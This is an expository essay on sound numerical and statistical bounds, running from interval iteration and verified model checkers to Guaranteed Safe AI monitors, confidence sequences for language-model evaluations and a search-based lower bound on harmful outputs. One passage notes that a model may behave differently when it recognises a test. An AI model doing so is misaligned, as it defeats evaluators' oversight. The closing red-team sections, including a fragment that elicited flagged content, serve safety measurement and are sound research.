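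Wimmer and colleagues proposed several remedies, including exact fractions, intervals and checkable certificates, but exact fractions took far too much time and memory in their experiments. Hartmanns built a version of the interval remedy. Processors can be set to round always down or always up, which is called directed rounding, and he rounded every operation on the lower list down and every operation on the upper list up. On the three-decimal machine, the lower list would give 0.333 × 0.333, rounded down to 0.110. The upper list would store 1/3 as 0.334 and round 0.334 × 0.334 up to 0.112. The range from 0.110 to 0.112 contains 1/9. On Hartmanns's test model, every version with directed rounding returned "unknown", which is the right verdict at that precision.

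With directed rounding, the two lists can stop changing while they are still some way apart, because rounding cancels each small improvement. The program must then return a wider range than the user asked for. Directed rounding can also slow the program, depending on the hardware. On one Intel laptop, it roughly doubled the running time with one set of processor instructions, but had almost no effect with a newer set that specifies the rounding direction in each instruction. Several popular programming languages, including Java and Python, offered no access to these rounding modes when Hartmanns wrote.

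### Checking an answer without trusting the program

Directed rounding helps only if programmers implement the right algorithm correctly. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omitted a detail that mattered for only 1 of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected values failed to converge on some inputs.

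One solution is for the program to supply evidence that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) designed such evidence, called a certificate, for MDPs in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. The certificate is mainly a list of claimed bounds, one for each state, and checking it takes one update per state.

A simplified version of their example has three states: working, failed and safely shut down. In each round, a working system fails with probability 1/3, shuts down safely with probability 1/3 and otherwise keeps working. Failure and safe shutdown are equally likely, so the true probability that the system eventually fails is 0.5.

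Suppose a program claims that 0.6 is an upper bound for the working state. The failed state has the value 1 and the safe state 0, so one update gives

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.533

This is no higher than 0.6, so the checker accepts the claim. If the program claims 0.4 instead, the update raises it to 0.467, so the checker rejects the claim. The check doesn't depend on how the program arrived at either number. Optimistic value iteration tests its guesses in the same way.

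A lower bound can't be checked just by reversing the test and accepting any list that an update doesn't lower, because false bounds can pass. Suppose the program outputs 0.9 as the lower bound for both the working state and the safe state. The safe state leads only to itself, so its value stays at 0.9. The working state's value becomes 1/3 + 0.3 + 0.3, or about 0.933. Neither value falls, so the checker would accept 0.9 as a lower bound on a probability of 0.5. This happens because the safe state's bound is supported only by itself.

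Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second list, which gives each state a rank. The failed state has rank 0, and every other state's rank must be at least one more than the lowest rank among its possible successors. The working state can have rank 1, because it can fail in one step. The safe state's rank would have to be at least one more than itself, so it must be infinite. The claim for any state with infinite rank must be 0. With the safe state at 0, an update lowers the working state's value from 0.9 to 0.633, so the checker rejects the claim of 0.9, but it still accepts a claim of 0.5.

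Ranks need more care when a policy chooses the actions and we want the largest failure probability. In the previous section's end component, two states lead to each other, and the only way out leads to failure or safety with probability 0.5 each. A false lower bound of 0.9 on both states survives an update because each state's bound supports the other's, and both states have a finite route to failure. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by counting only steps that use actions with a high enough failure probability to support the claimed bound. The way out has a failure probability of only 0.5, so it can't support a bound of 0.9. With that action excluded, both ranks are infinite and the checker rejects the bound.

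They added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 combinations of model and question, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. Either an exact method or an improved version of interval iteration produced valid certificates for 396 combinations (89%). Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid ones because rounding to the nearest number moved some values in the wrong direction. The improved version used directed rounding and mixed 5% of the old value into each update. Producing certificates typically made this version 1.5 to 4 times slower, and models with more than 10 million states usually ran out of time.

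The checker itself uses exact fractions, so its checks have no rounding error. Chatterjee and colleagues proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. For models with up to about a million states, the checker usually finished within 30 seconds. Certificates also exposed bugs in the new Storm code during development.

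### Proving the program correct

Kohlen and colleagues took the more direct route of proving an implementation of interval iteration correct, also in Isabelle/HOL. Their proof covers every step from the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level code that uses directed rounding. It shows that the true probability for every state lies between the two numbers the program returns, however early the program stops.

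The theorem does not guarantee that the two numbers end up close together. Kohlen and colleagues proved that they do in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the lists might stop changing before the numbers are close. In tests on 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states, the program always narrowed the gap to one in a million. It was about as fast as the unverified versions in mcsta, whereas earlier verified programs had often been orders of magnitude slower. It used about 20% more memory than the standard unverified version.

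Developers can keep changing a program that issues certificates because the checker examines every answer, but the checker needs the full model each time. A verified program needs no certificates, but its proof may need repair whenever the code changes.

Both relied on unverified code to turn a model's description into an MDP, and Kohlen and colleagues also used unverified code to merge end components. A bug in any of this code could produce a valid proof about the wrong MDP.

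On Kohlen and colleagues' benchmarks, directed rounding changed the results by well under one part in a million. One could fairly object that the probabilities in the model are never known that accurately anyway. Wimmer and colleagues had already replied that this doesn't excuse careless calculation once the analysts have agreed on the model's numbers. That seems right, especially now that careful calculation takes so little extra work. But inaccuracy in the model's own numbers is usually the bigger problem.

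### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

The 21-state chain finishes only after ten steps in a row in the same direction, and interval iteration treated each probability of 0.5 as exact. Suppose engineers know only that each one lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

In the worst case, every step towards failure has probability 0.51 and every step towards safety has probability 0.49. Each attempt then ends in failure with probability 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.00119 and in safety with probability 0.49¹⁰ ≈ 0.00080. Otherwise the system returns to the middle and tries again. The failure probability is therefore failure's share of the attempts that finish:

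0.51¹⁰ / (0.51¹⁰ + 0.49¹⁰) ≈ 0.599

In the best case the two numbers swap, which gives 0.401. The range from 0.401 to 0.599 is nearly 200 times as wide as the one that interval iteration left, and more computing will not narrow it. With a limit of 0.55, the original chain is acceptable, but the chain with uncertain probabilities stays undecided until someone learns more about the system.

To narrow the range to a width of 0.001, the engineers would have to know each probability to within about 0.00005. If they estimated a probability by watching the system, they would need about 9,600 observed moves from a state for a 95% confidence interval of ±0.01, and about 384 million for one of ±0.00005.

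The same small uncertainty does more damage in longer chains, because it affects every step that the system must take in a row:

| Steps in a row to finish | States | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.401 to 0.599 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.310 to 0.690 |
| 30 | 61 | 0.231 to 0.769 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.018 to 0.982 |

The chain is simple enough to work out by hand. For larger models, analysts can use an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability. At every step, the policy chooses both an action and the actual probabilities, which must stay within their ranges and add up to 1. The largest failure probability then covers the worst combination the ranges allow.

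There are infinitely many combinations, but Haddad and Monmege use an earlier result to find the worst one quickly. The algorithm gives each possible next state its lower probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. In one of their examples, an action can lead to three states, with probabilities in the ranges 0 to 1, 0 to 1/2 and 1/3 to 2/3. If the states' current failure values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the third state is the most dangerous and gets its maximum, 2/3. The second gets the remaining 1/3 and the first gets nothing, so the updated value is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.73. Starting with the least dangerous state instead gives the smallest value, about 0.37.

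With this change to the update, interval iteration works much as before. Haddad and Monmege also adapted the merging of end components, which is harder here because if a move's probability range includes 0, the system may not be able to make that move. An analyst can run the algorithm once for the smallest failure probability and once for the largest, then report the lower bound from the first run and the upper bound from the second. These bounds hold for every system whose probabilities lie within the stated ranges.

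The ranges don't account for a transition that the modellers left out. Suppose the system in the 21-state chain can also fail directly from the middle, with probability 0.001, and nobody noticed. Even if every other probability is exactly as modelled, each attempt ends in failure with probability about 0.00198 and in safety with probability about 0.00098. The true failure probability is then 0.669, which is outside both the original range and the wider one.

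### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees of this general kind. The proposal combines a world model of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the outputs against the specification before they take effect. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*: part of a system has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during its operation.

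The proposal asks for a bound on the probability of failure, and that bound need not be zero, as Agustin Martinez Suñe told one of the critics who read it as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. The proposal also accepts evidence weaker than a proved bound, such as a proof that a calculation will approach the right answer if it runs for long enough. Plain value iteration has such a proof, yet it returned 0.000977 when the true probability was 0.5. Martinez Suñe's version is safer because it requires a known rate of convergence, which an analyst could use to work out how long to wait.

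The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes, argues that any proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He cites the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers had guarantees that the landing software would run as designed, but none that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that a guarantee about the physical world would need detailed data on the world's starting conditions.

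Ammann, who doesn't speak for all the co-authors, agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann uses the term "sound overapproximation" for a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. Such a model doesn't need complete data on starting conditions either. Ammann also expects AI to help people build better models, and argues that other approaches to AI safety also rest on assumptions about the world, usually less explicit ones.

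The 21-state chain with uncertain probabilities is a small overapproximation of this kind, and it supports both sides. If the true probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the range from 0.401 to 0.599 is sound, even though nobody knows the exact values. With 201 states, the range is still sound, but it runs from 0.018 to 0.982, which is almost useless. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model of a complicated environment can allow for enough uncertainty to be sound and still give a narrow range. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to claim that this is feasible. Ammann's examples don't settle the matter. One is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned to play well enough to beat most human players, but, as Ammann notes, the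 simulation has no certified limit on its error.

Guarantees over shorter periods are easier to obtain. Over its first ten steps, the uncertain 21-state chain fails with probability between 0.00080 and 0.00119, so it passes a limit of 0.01. The proposal is to verify an AI system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes another check. This works if the system really does stop, but if operators renew the guarantee every ten steps, the small risks add up and the long-run failure probability could again be anywhere between 0.401 and 0.599.

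Ammann's other defence is a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they differ. This is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. The same critic thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for such a person. A monitor helps only if errors show up before the harm does. If a system drifts away from its predicted temperature, there may be time to switch to the backup. But in the chain with the overlooked direct route to failure, the first sign that the model was wrong could be the failure itself.

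## Evaluation results: ranges from a finite number of tests

Nobody can write out a language model in use as a list of states and probabilities, so evaluators run tests and count the failures. Suppose a developer draws 300 tests at random from the uses that matter, the results are independent, and the model passes every test. The true failure rate could be above 0. If it were 0.001, about 74% of batches of 300 tests would contain no failures, and if it were 0.005, about 22% would. So the developer needs a range, which will be wide because there are too few samples to narrow it.

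A few hundred tests is a realistic number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70% to 80% of their test items to tune prompts and settings and keep the rest for the reported result. A benchmark of 1,000 items would then leave 200 to 300 for that result.

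### Three ranges from the same 300 tests

According to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, evaluations of language models that report error bars at all mostly use the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. If p̂ is the observed failure rate in n tests, the 95% interval is

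p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The square root estimates how much p̂ would vary from one batch of tests to another. With no failures, p̂ is 0, so the square root is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, whether there were 3 tests or 3 million. This happens because the formula estimates the variation from the results themselves, and a batch without failures contains no variation, whatever the true failure rate.

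The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, starts from the possible true rates instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The method rules out every p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest p that remains solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This bound is one-sided because the whole 5% chance of error goes to the upper end. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end and runs from 0 to 0.0122. If there are failures, the method uses the chance of seeing that many or fewer, and a single failure in 300 tests raises the one-sided bound to about 0.0157. The guarantee holds for any true rate, because the bound is too low only when there are so few failures that the chance of seeing that many or fewer was less than 5%.

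Hoeffding's inequality is more general. It applies to the average of any independent results between 0 and 1, and limits the chance that the observed average falls short of the true one by ε or more:

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 300 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 600), or about 0.071.

| Method | Upper bound, one-sided 95% | Upper bound, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
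| Normal approximation | 0 | 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0099 | 0.0122 |
| Hoeffding | 0.071 | 0.078 |

Hoeffding's bound is seven times the Clopper-Pearson one because its margin doesn't depend on the failure rate p. The margin has to be wide enough for a rate near one half, where pass/fail results vary most, but results vary far less when failures are rare. If the true rate were 0.071, the chance of 300 tests with no failures would be about 3 in 10 billion, so ruling out only rates above that is very cautious. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when graders score each reply on a scale, where Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply.

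If the highest tolerable failure rate is 0.001, the normal approximation gives the verdict "acceptable". The other two methods correctly leave the matter undecided.

### The price of a small claim

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, a developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure, because ln 20 is about 3. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developer needs about 1.5/p² tests, so making p ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

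| Claimed upper bound | Failure-free tests, Clopper-Pearson | Failure-free tests, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

At one test per second, 3 million tests take five weeks and 1.5 trillion take about 47,000 years.

Good systems will often fail such a test too. A system with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit. A developer can avoid needing this margin only by using other evidence, such as a record of failure-free operation or, for a single prompt, a search through the model's possible outputs.

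### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations, where the true success rate is known, to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly from between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and calculated intervals by several methods. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some normal-approximation intervals shrank to a single point and others extended below 0 or above 1.

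The 92.5% coverage is close to the intended 95%, but it is an average over all success rates. Only about 1% of the simulated models would have had a failure rate below 0.01, and safety claims are mostly about models in that range. If the true failure rate is 0.001 and a developer runs 300 tests, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contains the true rate only about 26% of the time, because the other 74% of batches have no failures and give an interval from 0 to 0.

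*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) reports the same effect in statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by simulating random runs of a model instead of calculating them. In the paper's example, the expected value comes entirely from a rare outcome. Most sets of 500 runs missed that outcome, so the nominal 95% interval contained the true expected value only about 39% of the time.

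For simple pass/fail tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a credible interval as a replacement. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but calculates the variation from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The credible interval starts from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

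Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson and classify the Wilson interval as unsound. They require coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, whereas the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues measured average coverage. The difference matters when failures are very rare. After 300 clean tests, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.00008 to 0.0122. If the true rate is 0.00001, about 99.7% of 300-test batches will be clean and produce this interval, which excludes the true rate.

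The credible interval misses the true rate because its lower end is too high, so it overstates the risk. The upper ends hardly differ, at 0.0122 for both Clopper-Pearson and the credible interval and 0.0126 for Wilson. A developer who needs an upper bound on rare failures can therefore use Clopper-Pearson and get a bound about as tight as the others.

### Stopping when the range looks good

Like value iteration's old stopping rule, the normal approximation can make a result look most precise when the analyst has learned least. The old rule relied on the size of the latest change, which can be tiny even when the calculation still has far to go. The normal approximation estimates uncertainty from the variation among the results so far, which can be zero when no failure has turned up yet.

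The resemblance is even closer when a program recalculates the interval after every test and stops testing once the interval is narrow enough. If the first test is a pass, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0, so the program would stop after that test unless its programmers had set a minimum number of tests.

Budde and colleagues make the same comparison with value iteration, and note that researchers have paid much less attention to soundness in simulation. They surveyed the default methods of existing statistical model checkers. Five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities when the user fixed the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the tool determined when to stop.

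Replacing the normal approximation with Clopper-Pearson does not make this kind of stopping safe. Suppose a developer plans 299 tests to show that the failure rate is below 0.01. One test fails, so the developer extends the run to 473 tests, because one failure in 473 also gives a one-sided bound of just under 0.01. Each calculation is correct if the number of tests is fixed in advance. But a system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.01 now has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. If the developer also allows two failures in 628 tests, the figure rises to about 9.3%.

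The error gets much larger with more looks at the results. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated 10,000 series of pass/fail results and calculated a standard 95% interval at every sample size from 100 to 4,000. In about 42% of the series, the interval missed the true rate at some point. In about 12%, two of the intervals contradicted each other because they did not overlap. If a series could go on forever, a miss at some point would be practically certain.

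One remedy is to fix the number of tests before starting. Budde and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval of ±0.01 at any true failure rate requires 9,701 tests with Clopper-Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding's inequality. Fewer tests are enough when failures are rare, so a tester can also work in two steps. The first step uses part of the allowed 5% error probability on a rough estimate, and the second uses the rest on a final sample whose size depends on that estimate. Readers of a report can't tell from an interval how often the developer looked at the results, but a plan written beforehand would let them check whether the developer kept to it. The International Network's guidance describes such preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations.

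### Confidence sequences

The other remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges, one computed after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The developer can therefore check the results after every test and stop for any reason. The statistician Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1960s.

In Robbins' version, the developer first chooses a weighting over the possible failure rates. After each test, the range keeps every rate p for which

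chance of the results so far if the rate is p ≥ 0.05 × weighted average of that chance over all rates

With equal weights and no failures in n tests, the average is 1/(n + 1), so the range includes every p with (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05/(n + 1). After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound is about 0.029, compared with 0.0122 for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

A bet shows why this works. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each test against the claim that the failure rate is p. After n tests, the gambler's money equals the weighted average divided by the chance under p. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whenever they stop. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at £20 would profit on average. The range excludes p only when the money passes £20, so the chance that it ever excludes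 the true rate is at most 5%.

Pace and Salvan compared the two kinds of range on simulated series of measurements that follow a bell curve, checking every sample size from 10 to 4,000. The ordinary 95% interval missed the true average at some point in 54% of the series. Robbins' ranges missed it in at most 3.8%, depending on the weighting.

This freedom requires more tests. Getting the upper bound down to 0.01 takes 984 clean tests with equal weights, instead of 299 with a fixed plan and a one-sided bound. A weighting that gives more weight to small failure rates reduces the number needed. With a Beta(1, 100) weighting, which has an average failure rate of about 0.01, the bound after 300 clean tests is 0.0145, and 472 clean tests are enough for 0.01. Any weighting that covers every possible rate gives a valid sequence, provided the developer chooses it before seeing results. A poor choice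 only makes the ranges wider. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) extends such bounds to results that are not simply pass or fail, such as scores on a fixed scale.

Confidence sequences suit language models because each test can be expensive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a new model's answers from older models' answers to the same benchmark questions, then uses the predictions to choose which questions to ask. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the allowed error between two gaps, one between the questions asked so far and the whole pool of questions, and the other between the pool and the wider population it came from. Asking more questions from the same pool can close only the first gap.

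Among testing methods, a confidence sequence is the most similar to interval iteration, because an analyst can stop either one at any time. However, up to 5% of 95% confidence sequences will miss the true rate at some point.

### A certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems by an upper bound on their failure rate. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar rules require risk to be acceptable without specifying a numerical limit or a way to check compliance. A public authority would set the highest tolerable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer would then test the system, without needing access to its internal workings, and receive the certificate only if the upper bound is within the limit.

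The testing uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For each image that the system classifies correctly, RoMA works as follows:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image within the permitted range.
2. Record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and transform them if they don't.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that the confidence in a wrong answer crosses a set threshold.

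gRoMA averages these chances over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for the random choice of images.

The accuracy figures come from earlier studies. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On language models with random typing errors in the input, RoMA estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of altered inputs would cause no error, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%.

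Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit taken from aviation, one failure in a billion hours. They call it a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for any braking system. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size needed for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if every image gets a perfect score. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and could keep safe systems from being certified, but at this limit no system could pass.

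The margin also leaves out errors in the fitted curve. One of the two language-model estimates was too optimistic by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times the braking limit. gRoMA uses only images that the system classifies correctly, so its average excludes any pedestrian the system misses in an unaltered image.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limitations. Their method can't give a formal certificate when the scores don't follow a bell curve, as often happens with typing errors in text. Random sampling may miss a narrow range of inputs that causes catastrophic failures. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and it lapses if conditions of use change materially. The best part of the proposal is the requirement that an authority publish the limit before anyone measures the system. This requirement would work equally well with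 Clopper-Pearson and a limit that a feasible number of tests could support.

### Errors outside the interval

The bound of 0.0099 from 300 clean tests depends on the tests being independent, correctly graded and drawn from real use. If they are not, the true failure rate can be far above the bound.

Suppose the 300 tests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model passes or fails all ten wordings together. Then there are 30 independent tests, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.095 instead of 0.0099. Evaluators often correct the normal approximation for such groups by adding a term for results that deviate from the average together. With no failures, no result deviates from the average, so the added term is zero and the interval still runs from 0 to 0. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own success rate had the right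 coverage at every sample size.

A run of tests usually uses one style of prompt, one set of model settings and one grader. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals ignore the variation from these choices, and that their coverage gets worse as the data grow. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time with the tested style of prompt but 2% of the time on average across the styles people use. Three failures in 300 tests give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, which contains the 2% average. With 300 failures in 30,000 tests, the interval narrows to about 0.9% to 1.1%, which excludes it.

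Grading errors can hide failures altogether. If an automated grader catches only half of the failures, 300 passes show only that the true rate is below about 0.02. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the passes provide no evidence about that kind. The International Network's guidance recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, which gives an estimate of how many failures the grader misses. That estimate is also uncertain, and an interval for the failure rate should account for that uncertainty.

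Tests may also leave out some kinds of use. If they represent 95% of real use and nobody has tested the other 5%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.0099 + 0.05, or about 0.059. Even when tests cover every kind of use, the interval must be for the same population of questions as the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compared 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for that population are wider because they include uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. NIST also shows how a statistical model of question difficulty can narrow these intervals, though this requires more assumptions. A safety claim needs at least an interval for the wider population, which still covers only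 questions similar to those in the benchmark.

The bound also does not cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model states that it is being evaluated, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

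## Harmful answers from a language model: bounds for a single prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a person who keeps sending the same prompt may get many refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and had 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

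The failure probability for one prompt is the chance that a random answer to it is harmful. Sampling gives a range for this chance, but 300 harmless answers only narrow it to between 0 and about 0.012. A language model computes the probability of every possible next word before choosing one, and testers with access to these probabilities can use them to prove a lower bound above zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, often for prompts where sampling finds no harmful answer.

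### The tree of possible answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It stops when it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any piece of text is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

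Nazeri and colleagues also need a classifier that labels any text as harmful or harmless. It can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a human moderator. The failure probability is the total probability of all the harmful answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens allow about 10⁶⁴⁰ answers, which is too many to go through, but a program can add up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds.

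Take an invented model that starts its answer with "Sorry" (probability 0.95), "Sure" (0.04) or "Well" (0.01). A program has explored part of the tree:

| Text so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", then the answer ends | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | Harmless and complete |
| "Sorry, but" | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | Undecided |
| "Sure", then a dangerous instruction | 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012 | Harmful |
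| "Sure", then a joke, and the answer ends | 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028 | Harmless and complete |
| "Well" | 0.01 | Undecided |

The program has found one harmful branch, so the lower bound is 0.012. The true value can't be smaller, because the branches don't overlap and the program counts each one at its exact probability. The undecided branches can only add to the total. If "Sorry, but" leads to the dangerous instruction a tenth of the time, exploring it raises the bound by 0.0019, to 0.0139. If "Well" leads to the instruction half the time, exploring it too raises the bound to 0.0189, the true value.

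The program stopped at the dangerous instruction without checking what came after it. This is valid only if a harmful beginning stays harmful, whatever the model writes next. Nazeri and colleagues make this condition part of their definition of harm. A list of forbidden words always meets it, since later text can't remove a word, but a neural network classifier might not. It could label the instruction harmful, then label the longer answer harmless once the model adds that the recipe was fake. The 0.012 would then include answers that the classifier labels harmless, and the "lower bound" could be too high. Testers can avoid this by counting an answer as harmful if the classifier flags it at any point.

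### Finding the harmful branches sooner

The search order doesn't affect whether the bound is sound, but it largely determines how high the bound gets before the computing budget runs out. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while reading a text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, average the activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points towards harmful text.

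Each unfinished branch then gets a score:

(b / length + total similarity to the harmful direction) × probability of the branch

The total runs over all the model's layers, and the constant b gives short branches a chance even if they don't look harmful yet. The program spends half its budget on repeating these steps:

1. Pick the unfinished branch with the highest score.
2. Run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and keep the 10 or 20 likeliest tokens.
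3. Check each resulting text with the classifier. If it is harmful, add its probability to the lower bound and stop there. Otherwise, add it to the tree.

The program uses the other half to extend the most promising branches, repeatedly adding the most likely next token to each until the text becomes harmful or reaches the length limit.

If the harmful direction is wrong, the search wastes its budget on harmless branches, but the bound stays valid. The bound also never falls as the budget grows, so an analyst can stop at any time, as with the lower list in interval iteration. The second half of the published pseudocode never removes a harmful answer it has already counted, so a program that followed it exactly could pick the same answer again and add probability for it again. A one-line change fixes this, but without it the proof doesn't apply to the program.

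### Seven tests

Nazeri and colleagues tested three open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4) on requests about explosives, bank robbery and breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The classifier in most tests was a short list of keywords. The search and plain sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. They used the sampled answers to calculate the observed share of harmful answers and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

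They varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is low. These are the results at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, with the 10 likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model | Topic | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
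| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosives | 0 to 0.064 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi | 0.0058 to 0.161 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful answers and could give only 0 as a lower bound, while the search found harmful answers in all five. On one prompt, the search found a meaningless fragment that led the model to give the flagged content. The fragment was improbable but always among the ten most likely tokens, and ordinary testing would almost never find it.

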